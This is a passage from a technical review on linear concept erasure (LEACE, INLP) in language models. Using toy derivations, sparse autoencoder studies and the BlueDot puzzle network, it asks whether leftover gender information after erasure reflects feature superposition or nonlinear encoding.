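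Papers that apply this reasoning to erasure are hard to find. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. A concept is linearly represented if it contributes to the vector along a fixed direction, but it is linearly accessible only if a linear map can read it back. When features outnumber dimensions, the map from features to vectors compresses the feature space into a smaller one, where a flat boundary between two classes can become curved. The paper examines whether probes still work on new combinations of features. The argument about erasure also requires that deleting the mean difference leaves the curved boundary in place.

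They also estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the formulas contain unknown constants that the calculation sets to 1. The linear figure is also the number needed to guarantee recovery for every possible combination of active features. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), for a fixed combination, the number of dimensions sufficient for linear decoding grows only in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. A linear probe may therefore lose little on ordinary inputs. In BERT, a linear probe read gender almost perfectly before erasure, so interference was not hiding it.

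The other premise, that networks spread a concept over several features, has some direct support. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to express each of a model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that such dictionaries contain no pure "male" or "female" feature, only composites such as "human and male", which also respond to traits like hair and eyes. In image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) traces the concept "horse" to several correlated words as well as its own name. After an edit suppresses the word "horse", a prompt about a jockey can still produce an image of a horse.

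Evidence from the later layers of language models is less specific. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes switching off a block of units in one layer, then restoring an approximation of its output with a limited number of dimensions. In the first layer, four dimensions recovered 95 per cent of the effect, while layers 9 and 10 needed about 256. But a layer computes many concepts, so these figures don't show how many dimensions any one concept occupies.

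### Overlap alone leaves nothing behind

The ten hints all depend on gender. Suppose instead that the class $Z$ depends on feature 1 alone, the other features are jointly independent of $Z$, and the average of feature 1 differs between the classes. Then the derivation in the first section applies however many features share the space. LEACE deletes $w_1$, and no classifier can predict $Z$ from what remains. If the averages are equal, as in the earlier example with values of $\pm1$ and $\pm3$, the leftover comes from a nonlinear relation between the concept and a single feature.

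An experiment in *Hidden not Deleted* comes close to these assumptions. Its small autoencoders compress 16 features into four dimensions. Each feature is present on one input in ten, independently of the rest, and two of them, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. Before any edit, the model's own output for B separated inputs with B from those without it at an AUROC of 0.853, averaged over 30 models. After LEACE, the average was 0.502, indistinguishable from chance, and the error on A roughly doubled. The test is somewhat weak because it used the model's existing output instead of a new nonlinear probe trained on the edited vectors. The derivation predicts that such a probe would also fail.

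Crowding also adds nothing when several features do depend on the concept. To see why, compare the same feature values in two layouts, one with a separate dimension for each feature and one squeezed into fewer dimensions by $D$. Let $M_f$ be the matrix that LEACE uses in the roomy layout and $M_x$ the one it uses in the crowded layout. For two classes, $M_f$ changes $f$ only by a multiple of $\Delta$, apart from a constant, and $M_x D$ maps $\Delta$ to zero. So, apart from constants,

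$$M_x\,x \;=\; M_x D f \;=\; (M_x D)\,(M_f f).$$

Multiplying the edited roomy vector by a fixed matrix gives the edited crowded one, and a neural network can include that matrix in its first layer. The best network of a given size therefore does at least as well on the roomy version as on the crowded one. So for a fixed set of features, crowding can reduce what LEACE leaves but never increase it.

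This limits what a measure of superposition can predict. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) computes the entropy of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds and converts it into an effective number of features per neuron. In toy models with known features, this number closely tracked the true degree of superposition. A high value would show that the network had packed its features tightly, but it would not imply a large leftover, because the leftover depends on how those features vary with the concept and with one another.

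### The triangle, crowded and uncrowded

The earlier trio of features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, makes the point visible. Exactly one of them is now active on each input, with value 1, and each is active a third of the time. Their directions are:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The concept to erase is whether feature 1 is active. The average over all inputs is zero and the average when feature 1 is active is $w_1$, so the covariance with the concept points along the horizontal axis. The data have equal variance in every direction, so LEACE is an orthogonal projection that deletes the horizontal coordinate. The remaining vertical coordinate is 0 if feature 1 was active, and $+0.87$ or $-0.87$ if it was not. Both classes have mean zero, but a probe that thresholds the coordinate's absolute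 value at 0.4 recovers feature 1 without error.

This looks like a clear case of superposition defeating linear erasure, with three features in two dimensions. But suppose each feature has its own dimension, with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The average input is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and subtracting it leaves

$$\left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right).$$

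Each of these has length $\sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.82, and the angle between any two is 120 degrees, so they form a slightly smaller version of the same triangle. LEACE moves the first point to the centre and the other two to $(0, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and $(0, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, each 0.71 from the centre. A threshold on distance from the centre again recovers feature 1 perfectly, even though no two feature directions overlap.

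Now return to the plane and let the three features switch on independently, each a third of the time. LEACE deletes the horizontal coordinate as before, and the vertical one is $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(f_2 - f_3)$, which has nothing to do with feature 1. So the leftover depends on how the features occur together and is the same in both layouts:

| Layout of the three features | Exactly one active | Independent |
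|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, 120 degrees apart | feature 1 fully recoverable | nothing recoverable |
| Three dimensions, at right angles | feature 1 fully recoverable | nothing recoverable |

Interference does not predict the leftover either. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that overlap matters only when both features are active, and they define the effective interference between two features as $(w_i \cdot w_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$. In the crowded triangle with exactly one feature active, the product $f_i f_j$ is always zero, so the effective interference is zero, yet the leftover is complete. When the features are independent, the effective interference is $-\tfrac12 \times \tfrac19$, or about $-0.06$, for each pair, and there is no leftover.

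Mutually exclusive features are common in real data, and the size of the leftover depends on how many alternatives there are. Each of the biographies has one of 28 professions. If a network gave each profession a feature and all were equally frequent, erasing "nurse" would move the nurses to the centre and every other profession to a distance of $\sqrt{26/27}$, about 0.98, from it. With two exclusive features that distance is zero, so LEACE would completely remove a feature for "he" and an opposing one for "she".

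Finding such a shape in a trained model proves little by itself. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* examines the claim that language models arrange categories, such as kinds of animal, as the corners of a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to more dimensions. The procedure used to support that claim also produced simplices from random sets of words and from untrained word vectors, because a small set of points in a high-dimensional space almost always forms one.

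### Linear and nonlinear superposition

The strong form of the superposition case relies on a nonlinear decoder recovering features that a linear one cannot. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* uses this difference to define two kinds of superposition. Features are in linear superposition if their directions overlap but a linear decoder still recovers their values to a stated accuracy. They are in nonlinear superposition if some decoder reaches that accuracy but no linear one does. The paper measures accuracy by $R^2$, the share of a feature's variance that the decoder reproduces.

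The smallest example of nonlinear superposition stores two rarely active, independent features in one number, $x = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder assigns positive values to feature 1 and negative values to feature 2, so it is wrong only when both are active. Shi and colleagues show that this decoder's $R^2$ approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of $\tfrac12$, because $f_1$ contributes half the variance of $x$.

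Yet erasing feature 1 from this representation leaves nothing behind. The representation has only one dimension, and because the class means differ along it, LEACE deletes it, along with feature 2. The triangle with one active feature is the reverse case. Its features are in linear superposition, since $f_1 = (1 + 2\,w_1\cdot x)/3$ exactly, but a nonlinear decoder can still fully recover feature 1 after erasure. Whether a feature needs a nonlinear decoder before erasure therefore does not predict whether a nonlinear decoder can recover it afterwards.

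The distinction matters more for how networks arrange features that tend to occur together. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, learned to compress sparse features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. In the standard account that grew out of that work, features are independent and interference is noise. A network in this account keeps feature directions as far apart as it can, and a ReLU filters out the remaining interference. Features of real text do not occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies correlated features using autoencoders trained on 1.6 million Wikipedia passages. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage, so the true features and their correlations are known.

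Interference can help when features are correlated, an effect called constructive interference. "Christmas" and "December" often appear in the same passage, and the trained autoencoder gives them aligned directions. If both words are present, the overlap from "December" strengthens the reading for "Christmas". Contributions from all twelve months together nearly cancel, so a passage that lists every month does not produce a false "Christmas". A ReLU with a negative threshold can still suppress remaining errors, such as when a passage contains words that usually appear with "Christmas" but not "Christmas" itself.

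The word "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct when given alone, but in real passages its $R^2$ exceeded 0.5. In 81 per cent of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. So part of the decoder's reconstruction of "Beatles" comes from words such as the band members' surnames, much as proxies reveal gender.

In a single 800-dimensional autoencoder, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition, with an $R^2$ of 0.5 as the threshold. In a separate test on the twelve months in a 1,000-dimensional autoencoder, a linear decoder achieved an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no month's direction was at right angles to the others. The directions formed a circle in calendar order because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones.

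Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favors such arrangements. To read features separately and filter the interference, a network needs every direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights for 10,000 features sum to about 10,000. If the features' correlations confine most of their variation to $m$ dimensions, a projection onto those dimensions reconstructs them nearly as well, and the sum is only $m$, for example 800 instead of 10,000. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a ring, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions and separated them with the ReLU.

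Aligned directions count against the superposition explanation, because linear erasure removes more of a concept when its features point the same way. If the ten hints of gender in the earlier example all share one direction $w$, the vector is the number of hints times $w$, LEACE deletes that one dimension, and nothing is left. If every pair of hints instead has an inner product of 0.9, the differences between hints, which carry the whole leftover, shrink to $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about a third, of their size at right angles. This makes them harder to read in noisy vectors. Networks that rely on constructive interference should therefore lose more of a correlated concept to linear erasure.

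The 13 language models are only a rough check on this, because they also differ in training data and depth, which could hide an effect of width. After LEACE, an MLP predicted gender about equally well from the smallest vectors and the largest, so there is no sign that narrower models lose more. It is also hard to settle the matter by using sparse autoencoders to find the feature directions, because an autoencoder's design affects how much overlap it finds. Costa and Tolooshams show that autoencoders are commonly constrained to use the same unit-length directions to read and write features, and that this pushes features that are active together towards right angles. A dictionary trained that way could understate how closely a network had aligned those features.

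### Crowding makes thorough erasure expensive

Overlap matters when someone tries to remove the leftover by deleting more directions. If a hundred features each reveal a little about gender, deleting all their directions would remove them. If all feature directions were at right angles, this would leave unrelated features intact. But when there are more features than dimensions, the directions overlap, and those of the gender-correlated features may span the whole space. Deleting them all would then delete the entire vector.

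Suppose $n$ unit-length feature directions are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, so that $DD^{\mathsf T} = (n/d)\,I$. Stopping earlier, after deleting any $r$ dimensions, then removes a fraction $r/d$ of the features' squared length on average. In the speech experiment described earlier, hiding the identity of new speakers required deleting 700 of 768 dimensions. Under this assumption, the average feature would have lost 91 per cent of its squared length, which is consistent with the damage to information about speech sounds.

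*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from contrasting examples can pick up features that happen to occur with the concept. The mean difference $\sum_i \Delta_i w_i$ mixes features in this way by construction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes the practical result, that linear erasers also remove information needed for other tasks. It cites several methods that delete a different subspace to limit the loss.

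Attempts to remove all traces of a concept have caused similar damage. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, a method that stopped indirect prompts from producing horses also degraded pictures of donkeys and zebras. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, deleting the composite features for gender made hair harder to recognize in photographs of faces. The researchers reduced the harm by using a linear classifier to combine the features into one "male minus female" direction, which cancels the shared "human" part. But the edit is then limited to a single direction again, so the separate features may still reveal gender.

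### Nonlinear functions with directions of their own

Even dependence among features is sometimes hard to distinguish from nonlinear encoding. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) studies networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials. The researchers subtracted from each internal vector the part that a linear regression could predict from chemical composition. A linear probe could no longer estimate the average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone, but gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, still recovered it with an $R^2$ between 0.68 and 0.95. According to the paper, the vectors also contain nonlinear functions of composition, from which the trees reconstructed what the regression had removed.

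That explanation does not rule out linear features. Whether a material contains both a metal and oxygen is a nonlinear function of how much of each element it has. A network could still represent "metal oxide" as one feature with a fixed direction, and the regression would remove only the part of that feature that is linear in composition. The trees would recover atomic mass from the rest. The encoding is nonlinear in the element fractions, but if "metal oxide" counts as a feature, the same vector is a sum of features along directions, and the leftover comes from the dependence between those features. Without an independent way to decide what counts as a feature, one can reconcile almost any leftover with the linear representation hypothesis by adding features.

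A network can also combine the two kinds of encoding. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) extends the definition of superposition to sums of vectors, one from each concept's subspace, which may have several dimensions. A concept could then trace a circle, which no single direction captures, within a subspace that overlaps with those of many other concepts.

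## The case that the concept itself is encoded nonlinearly

The rival explanation is that some concepts are not encoded as directions. Training rewards a network only for its outputs, so a middle layer can store a concept in any form that later layers can decode. Those layers can compare distances and approximate the product of two values read from the vector. A concept stored as a distance or a product need not shift the average vector, and if it doesn't, a method that equalizes class means removes nothing. The best-known proofs that language models represent concepts linearly do not rule this out. As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, those proofs apply only to the last layer, where a linear map turns the vector into scores for the next word.

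### What linear erasure does to each form

Polynomial degree is a natural measure of how nonlinear an encoding is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider families of probes whose scores are weighted sums of finitely many functions. They require that shifting, rotating or stretching the coordinates always turns a probe into another member of its family. Only the polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this requirement, and linear probes are the degree-one case.

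The table applies this measure to small examples made for this report. $A$ and $B$ are independent, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.

| Form | Vector $x$ | Concept | Lowest-degree polynomial that separates the classes | Effect of LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | $Ru$, with $u$ a random unit vector | whether $R$ is 1 or 3 | $x \cdot x$, degree 2 | none |
| Product | $(A, B)$ | $AB$ | $x_1x_2$, degree 2 | none |
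| Circle | $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, 30 degrees per month | odd or even month | $\cos 6\theta$, degree 6 | none |
| Circle | the same | which month | one linear score per month | deletes the plane |
| Layered magnitudes | $A + \tfrac12 B$ | $B$ | $x^3 - x$, degree 3 | deletes the line, and $A$ with it |

The product row is the exclusive-or, a problem that no linear classifier can solve. When $AB = +1$, the vector is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ with equal probability, so its mean is zero. When $AB = -1$, it is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ with equal probability, so its mean is also zero. Because the class means are equal, LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. The classes differ only in the covariance between the two entries, which is $+1$ when $AB = +1$ and $-1$ when $AB = -1$.

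Whether linear erasure removes an exclusive-or depends on how balanced its two variables are. Let $a$ and $b$ be the averages of $A$ and $B$. The covariance of $A$ with the product is $b(1-a^2)$, and that of $B$ is $a(1-b^2)$. If $A$ is balanced and $B$ is not, only $A$ is correlated with the product. LEACE deletes $A$, and $B$ alone carries no information about the product because $A$ was equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the exclusive-or is completely erased. If both variables are $+1$ on 60 per cent of inputs, LEACE deletes the sum $A+B$ and keeps the difference $A-B$. The difference is 0 when the two agree and $\pm2$ when they disagree, so a quadratic probe still recovers the concept without error.

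For the circle, the outcome depends on the label. If the label is whether the month is odd or even, the two classes form hexagons with the same centre, and their moments match up to the fifth order, so even an eraser that equalized covariances would not change them. If the label is the month itself, the twelve class means are the twelve points on the circle, and LEACE deletes the whole plane. LEACE can also erase a concept encoded in layered magnitudes. The four possible values of $A + \tfrac12B$ alternate between the classes of $B$, so reading $B$ exactly takes a cubic. But the class means are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so LEACE removes the only dimension. A nonlinearly encoded concept therefore does not always survive LEACE, and the class means have to be checked in each case.

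### A network that hides "country"

The clearest example comes from a contest, *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. In 2026 BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small trained network and asked entrants to find the one feature that it did not represent linearly, explain that feature's geometry, and train another network with a stranger geometry.

In the network, a fixed sentence encoder called MiniLM turns a short text into 384 numbers. Five further layers then predict eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text is a question or mentions food, a person or a country. A linear probe on the second layer's 64 outputs detects seven of the features with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", its AUROC is 0.487, no better than guessing, while an MLP reaches 0.987.

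To work out how "country" was encoded, an entrant first checked whether the label was a logical combination of two others. None of 63 combinations matched it more than 51.2 per cent of the time. A probe with quadratic terms, fitted to the eight directions of greatest variance, reached an AUROC of 0.973. Most of the probe's performance came from one axis, which lay close to the direction for "food" (cosine 0.87). The square of the projection onto the food direction alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. Food was not a proxy for country, because the two labels are independent in the data, where their four combinations occur 368, 386, 381 and 365 times.

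A simple formula captures this arrangement. Let $F$ be $+1$ for texts that mention food and $-1$ for the rest, and let $C$ be the same for countries. The position along the food axis is roughly

$$t = F\,(2 - C).$$

The sign of $t$ encodes food and its size encodes country, since $t$ is $\pm1$ for texts that mention a country and $\pm3$ for the others. This is the one-dimensional example from the first section, now in a trained network. Squaring $t$ gives $t^2 = 5 - 4C$, which doesn't depend on $F$.

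Another entry, *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, describes the same code as an exclusive-or with food. Multiplying such a coordinate by the sign of food raised a linear probe's accuracy for "country" from 43 to 93 per cent. Both descriptions work because $Ft = 2 - C$. The entry also reports that the two classes have the same mean, so LEACE would change these vectors very little, and an MLP should read "country" almost as well afterwards.

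*BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* describes a plane in which the angle encodes food and sentiment and the distance from the centre encodes country. The network uses this distance to answer "country". Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed that answer 82.1 per cent of the time, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it 99.2 per cent of the time. The other seven answers changed in about 1 per cent of cases. Setting every text to the same position in the plane reduced accuracy on "country" to 50.1 per cent.

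The same entry traced the loss of the linear version to the second layer's ReLU. Just before the ReLU, the vector holds "country" twice. One copy is linear and sits in 53 components that are negative for almost every text, so the ReLU deletes it by setting them to zero. The other is the distance from the centre, which already predicts "country" with 93.1 per cent accuracy. Applying LEACE just before the ReLU instead would delete the linear copy and should leave most of the other. A linear probe would then fail and an MLP would succeed, as happens with gender in BERT.

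This shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it occurs, because BlueDot built this one small network to have a nonlinear feature. The analyses are posts on the forum LessWrong.

### Training against a linear adversary

Several entrants made their own nonlinear encodings by training a network against a linear classifier, which is trained to predict "country" from one of the network's layers. A technique called gradient reversal flips the sign of the classifier's training signal before it reaches the earlier layers, so those layers learn to make the classifier fail. Because the network must still predict "country" at its output, the layer has to keep the information in some nonlinear form.

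One entrant gave "country" two dimensions, and training determined the shape. The country texts formed two clumps with the other texts in a band between them. A linear probe's AUROC was 0.519 and an MLP's was 0.974. When the entrant also tried to force the country texts into two discs, the discs did not form and the linear AUROC rose to 0.650.

*Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature* trained a network to encode "country" in a shape chosen in advance. The network had to place texts that mention a country on an inner sphere and all others on an outer one, using three of the layer's 64 entries. At first, training included no linear adversary, and the radius predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.9998, but so did a linear probe on the whole layer. The network's output also barely depended on the spheres, since replacing a text's position on one sphere with a position on the other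 changed its score for "country" by only 0.02. The paper then added the adversary, along with penalties that forced the later layers to use the spheres. The linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.574, the radius still gave 0.9997, and the same replacement now changed the score by 3.08.

Linear copies of a concept are hard to remove. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* tried to store sentiment as a ring in a layer that other features also used. The radius predicted sentiment correctly 98 per cent of the time, but a linear probe on the whole layer was still 93 per cent accurate. Without strong pressure, these networks kept a linear copy and used it. BERT's developers did not train it against a linear adversary, so these experiments give little reason to expect BERT to encode gender without a linear copy.

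### Circles, layers and curves in larger models

Language models contain encodings that need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the directions in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries and looked for groups that do not split into simpler features. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in a circle, in calendar order, and the months arranged in another circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". When the researchers moved a vector to another day's place on the circle and set everything else to its average, the effect in the early layers was nearly as large as that of replacing the whole vector.

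Days and months fit a circle well, and Engels and colleagues found few other cases they could interpret. They could not say whether their search missed some or few exist. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), models represent cyclic time as circles, historical time as open curves and maps as curved sheets, and simple statistics of which words occur together in text can account for all three shapes.

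Points may also lie on a circle without the network storing anything between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the space between two days. When they moved a vector around the circle at a steady speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Times of day shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The superposition explanation already allows for seven mutually exclusive features with overlapping directions, which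 would look much the same.

Numbers and dates trace longer curves. In Llama 2, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* fitted curves to the release years of about 29,500 songs, films and books. It writes the position for a year $z$ as

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z),$$

where each $f_k$ is a function of the year that a linear probe can read and each $u_k$ is a direction. The more the curve bends, the more such functions it makes readable, and in Llama 2 a linear probe can roughly separate the decades. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, propose that the distance along such a curve reflects how closely related two values are.

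When a concept is encoded along a curve, linear erasure can leave some information about it. Suppose a model represents three equally common years, coded as $z = -1$, $0$ and $1$, with the vector $(z, z^2)$. Linearly erasing the year as a number removes the first entry, but the second still distinguishes the middle year from the other two. Erasing the years as three separate classes removes both entries.

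The strongest case of a magnitude code comes from a small recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. The networks with 512 or more units gave each position its own subspace. The smallest ones gave every symbol a single direction and marked its position by size, so that the vector was roughly

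$$h = \sum_j \gamma^{\,j}\, e(\text{symbol}_j), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1 .$$

The network reads off the largest term, subtracts it and goes on to the next. With 64 units, edits based on a separate subspace for each position never produced the intended sequence, while edits that changed a symbol at the right scale succeeded 87 per cent of the time.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network learned a nonlinear code instead of superposing its features because it lacked room for a linear one. Linear storage would need about 300 distinguishable directions in 64 dimensions, whereas the layered code needs only 30. However, this code differs from the information that survives linear erasure, which an ordinary MLP can read. An MLP that tried to read the whole sequence at once from the layered code failed, just as a linear probe did.

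Products are perhaps the most relevant form of nonlinear encoding, and they arise when researchers probe for a variable other than those the network encodes linearly. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers instead labelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Colour is the product of ownership and whose turn it is, with each coded as $\pm1$. A nonlinear probe that can also read whose turn it is could recover the colour by multiplying the two.

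Quadratic probes help in language models too. Lee and Kondor found that adding a single product of two linear readings to a linear probe raised its AUROC by 16.8 to 20.0 points on a task that tests agreement between tokens, across several sizes of the Pythia models. Agreement is a relation between two things, so a product is a natural way to express it even if the model stores each of them linearly.

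It is uncertain how common such forms are. Lee, Canby and colleagues list eleven papers with examples of linear representation and six with counterexamples, but that ratio is a poor guide to frequency because most of the field's tools are designed to find only directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear, universal and disentangled directions "almost certainly false" for language models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* would treat everything as nonlinear until someone proves otherwise.

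The kinds of concept among the survey's counterexamples matter more than the number of counterexamples. Most are cyclic or ordered quantities, such as days, numbers and positions in a sequence. The survey lists gender as linear, based on word pairs such as "king" and "queen" in the last layer of Llama 2. Work on kernel erasure, covered in a later section, gives more support to a nonlinear encoding of gender.

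### Gender is already linear before erasure

A two-valued concept cannot have a curved encoding by itself. Suppose the vector is $\phi(Z) + u$, with $u$ independent of the concept $Z$. Any $\phi$ takes only two values, and two points lie on a line, so the derivation in the first section applies and LEACE removes all information about $Z$. A nonlinear encoding of a two-valued label therefore needs a second variable that changes how the label affects the vector, as food does in BlueDot's network. Most of the evidence from circles and curves concerns concepts with many values, so it reveals little about how a two-valued gender label is encoded.

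The larger difficulty for the nonlinear explanation is that linear probes predict gender from BERT's biography vectors with about 99 per cent accuracy before erasure. If the encoding were purely nonlinear, like that of "country" after the ReLU, they would have scored near chance. After LEACE removes one of the 768 dimensions, an MLP still predicts gender with 98.6 per cent accuracy. For the nonlinear explanation to hold, the other 767 dimensions must therefore contain a second copy of gender that is nearly as accurate as the first.

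Its best reply is that the second copy may be a side effect of the first. Suppose that the direction for gender differs somewhat between two groups of professions. Let $C$ be gender and $S$ the group, each $\pm1$, balanced and independent, and let the vector be

$$x = \left(C,\; \tfrac12\,CS,\; S\right).$$

The direction for gender is $(1, \tfrac12)$ in one group and $(1, -\tfrac12)$ in the other, 53 degrees apart. A linear probe reads gender perfectly from the first entry. All covariances between the entries are zero, so LEACE deletes the first entry and leaves the other two unchanged. Neither of those predicts gender by itself, but twice their product equals the gender label $C$, so a quadratic probe still recovers gender without error. The network here has only a gender direction that varies with context, with no separate store for gender.

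Researchers can test this version by fitting LEACE separately in each group. Within one group, $S$ is constant and the vector moves along a single line as gender changes, so LEACE would delete that line and leave no gender information. If professions cause the variation in the biographies, fitting by profession should remove much of the leftover gender information. If the leftover information is in many hints that vary within a profession, most of it should remain.

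Like Barin-Pacela and colleagues, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. It leaves open the related question of when a concept can be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. In the example, the linear probe's success on the first entry shows only that gender has an average direction.

### Where superposition ends

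The entrant who found the food axis called it an example of superposition because two independent features share one direction. That sense of the word is broad enough to cover both explanations, so no experiment could distinguish them without a narrower definition.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argues that the important properties of a linear representation are that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. He considers it less important whether a feature has one dimension or several. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, since each lies in a small subspace and its component there is added to the rest of the vector.

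BlueDot's network fails the addition test because mentioning a country moves the vector in opposite directions, depending on whether the text also mentions food. Adding a country lowers $t$ from 3 to 1 if the text mentions food and raises it from $-3$ to $-1$ if it doesn't.

The weekdays come much closer to passing. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six. Changing the excerpt moved all seven vectors together and largely preserved their arrangement. Subtracting each excerpt's average reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Strength also works roughly as Olah describes. As a prompt became more ambiguous between two days, the vector moved towards the centre along one day's spoke.

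From here on, a leftover counts as superposition only if it sits in features that meet two conditions. Each feature must add its own fixed direction to the vector, regardless of the other features, and each must have a different average in the two classes. The ten hints of gender in the previous section meet both conditions. "Country" fails the first. The colour of an Othello piece fails the second if neither ownership nor whose turn it is predicts colour on its own in the data. Both cases count as nonlinear encoding, as does a gender direction that changes with profession.

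Someone could still make the sum additive by listing the four combinations of food and country as four separate features, each with its own fixed position on the axis. To rule this out, researchers have to fix the list of features before they look at the leftover, and they cannot add combinations of listed features later. BlueDot's eight labels provide such a list. For the materials networks in the previous section, the conclusion depends on whether the list includes "metal oxide" from the start.

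## What repeating the erasure should do under each explanation, and what it does

How well repeated erasure separates the two explanations depends on the method. If many small features carry gender, each round should remove a few of them and a probe's accuracy should fall gradually. If the network stores gender as one distance or product, accuracy should collapse as soon as an edit destroys it. Fitting LEACE a second time to vectors it has already edited removes nothing. INLP fits linear classifiers in rounds, but the number of rounds depends largely on how unevenly the vectors vary. Training a new nonlinear probe in each round and editing the vectors so that it fails is more informative, although this method was designed to erase concepts rather than count features.

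### A second pass of LEACE

After LEACE, every class has the same mean on the examples used to fit the eraser, so the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero. A second fit to the same vectors computes the projection $P$ onto the subspace spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. These columns are now all zero, so $P = 0$ and the formula returns every vector unchanged. Reusing the first map also changes nothing, since *LEACE* shows that applying its matrix twice has the same effect as applying it once. INLP has no direction to delete either, because the linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy has zero weights when the class means are equal. Both explanations predict all of these results, so the results can't distinguish between them.

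The first erasure makes the class means equal only on the examples used to fit it, so a second pass on new examples still removes something. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, using artificial vectors with 1,024 entries, of which only the first determined the class. They removed the difference between the sample means and trained a new linear classifier on separate data. Its AUROC was 0.881 when the means came from 100 examples and 0.572 when they came from 8,000. Someone who kept fitting erasers to new samples could mistake this estimation error for further features.

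After an erasure, a later layer's nonlinear steps may turn leftover information back into a difference between class means, which LEACE can then erase. *LEACE* therefore also describes "concept scrubbing", which fits an eraser at each layer in turn, on vectors that the earlier erasers have changed. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

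### Why INLP needs many rounds

INLP deletes the direction of the best classifier, which is usually not the direction in which the class means differ. Suppose that both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between their means. The best linear classifier then has the weight vector

$$a = \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class vary a lot, because a difference there is a less reliable sign of the class. The classifier therefore tilts away from $\delta$ towards directions with less variation within each class, so deleting $a$ leaves part of $\delta$ behind.

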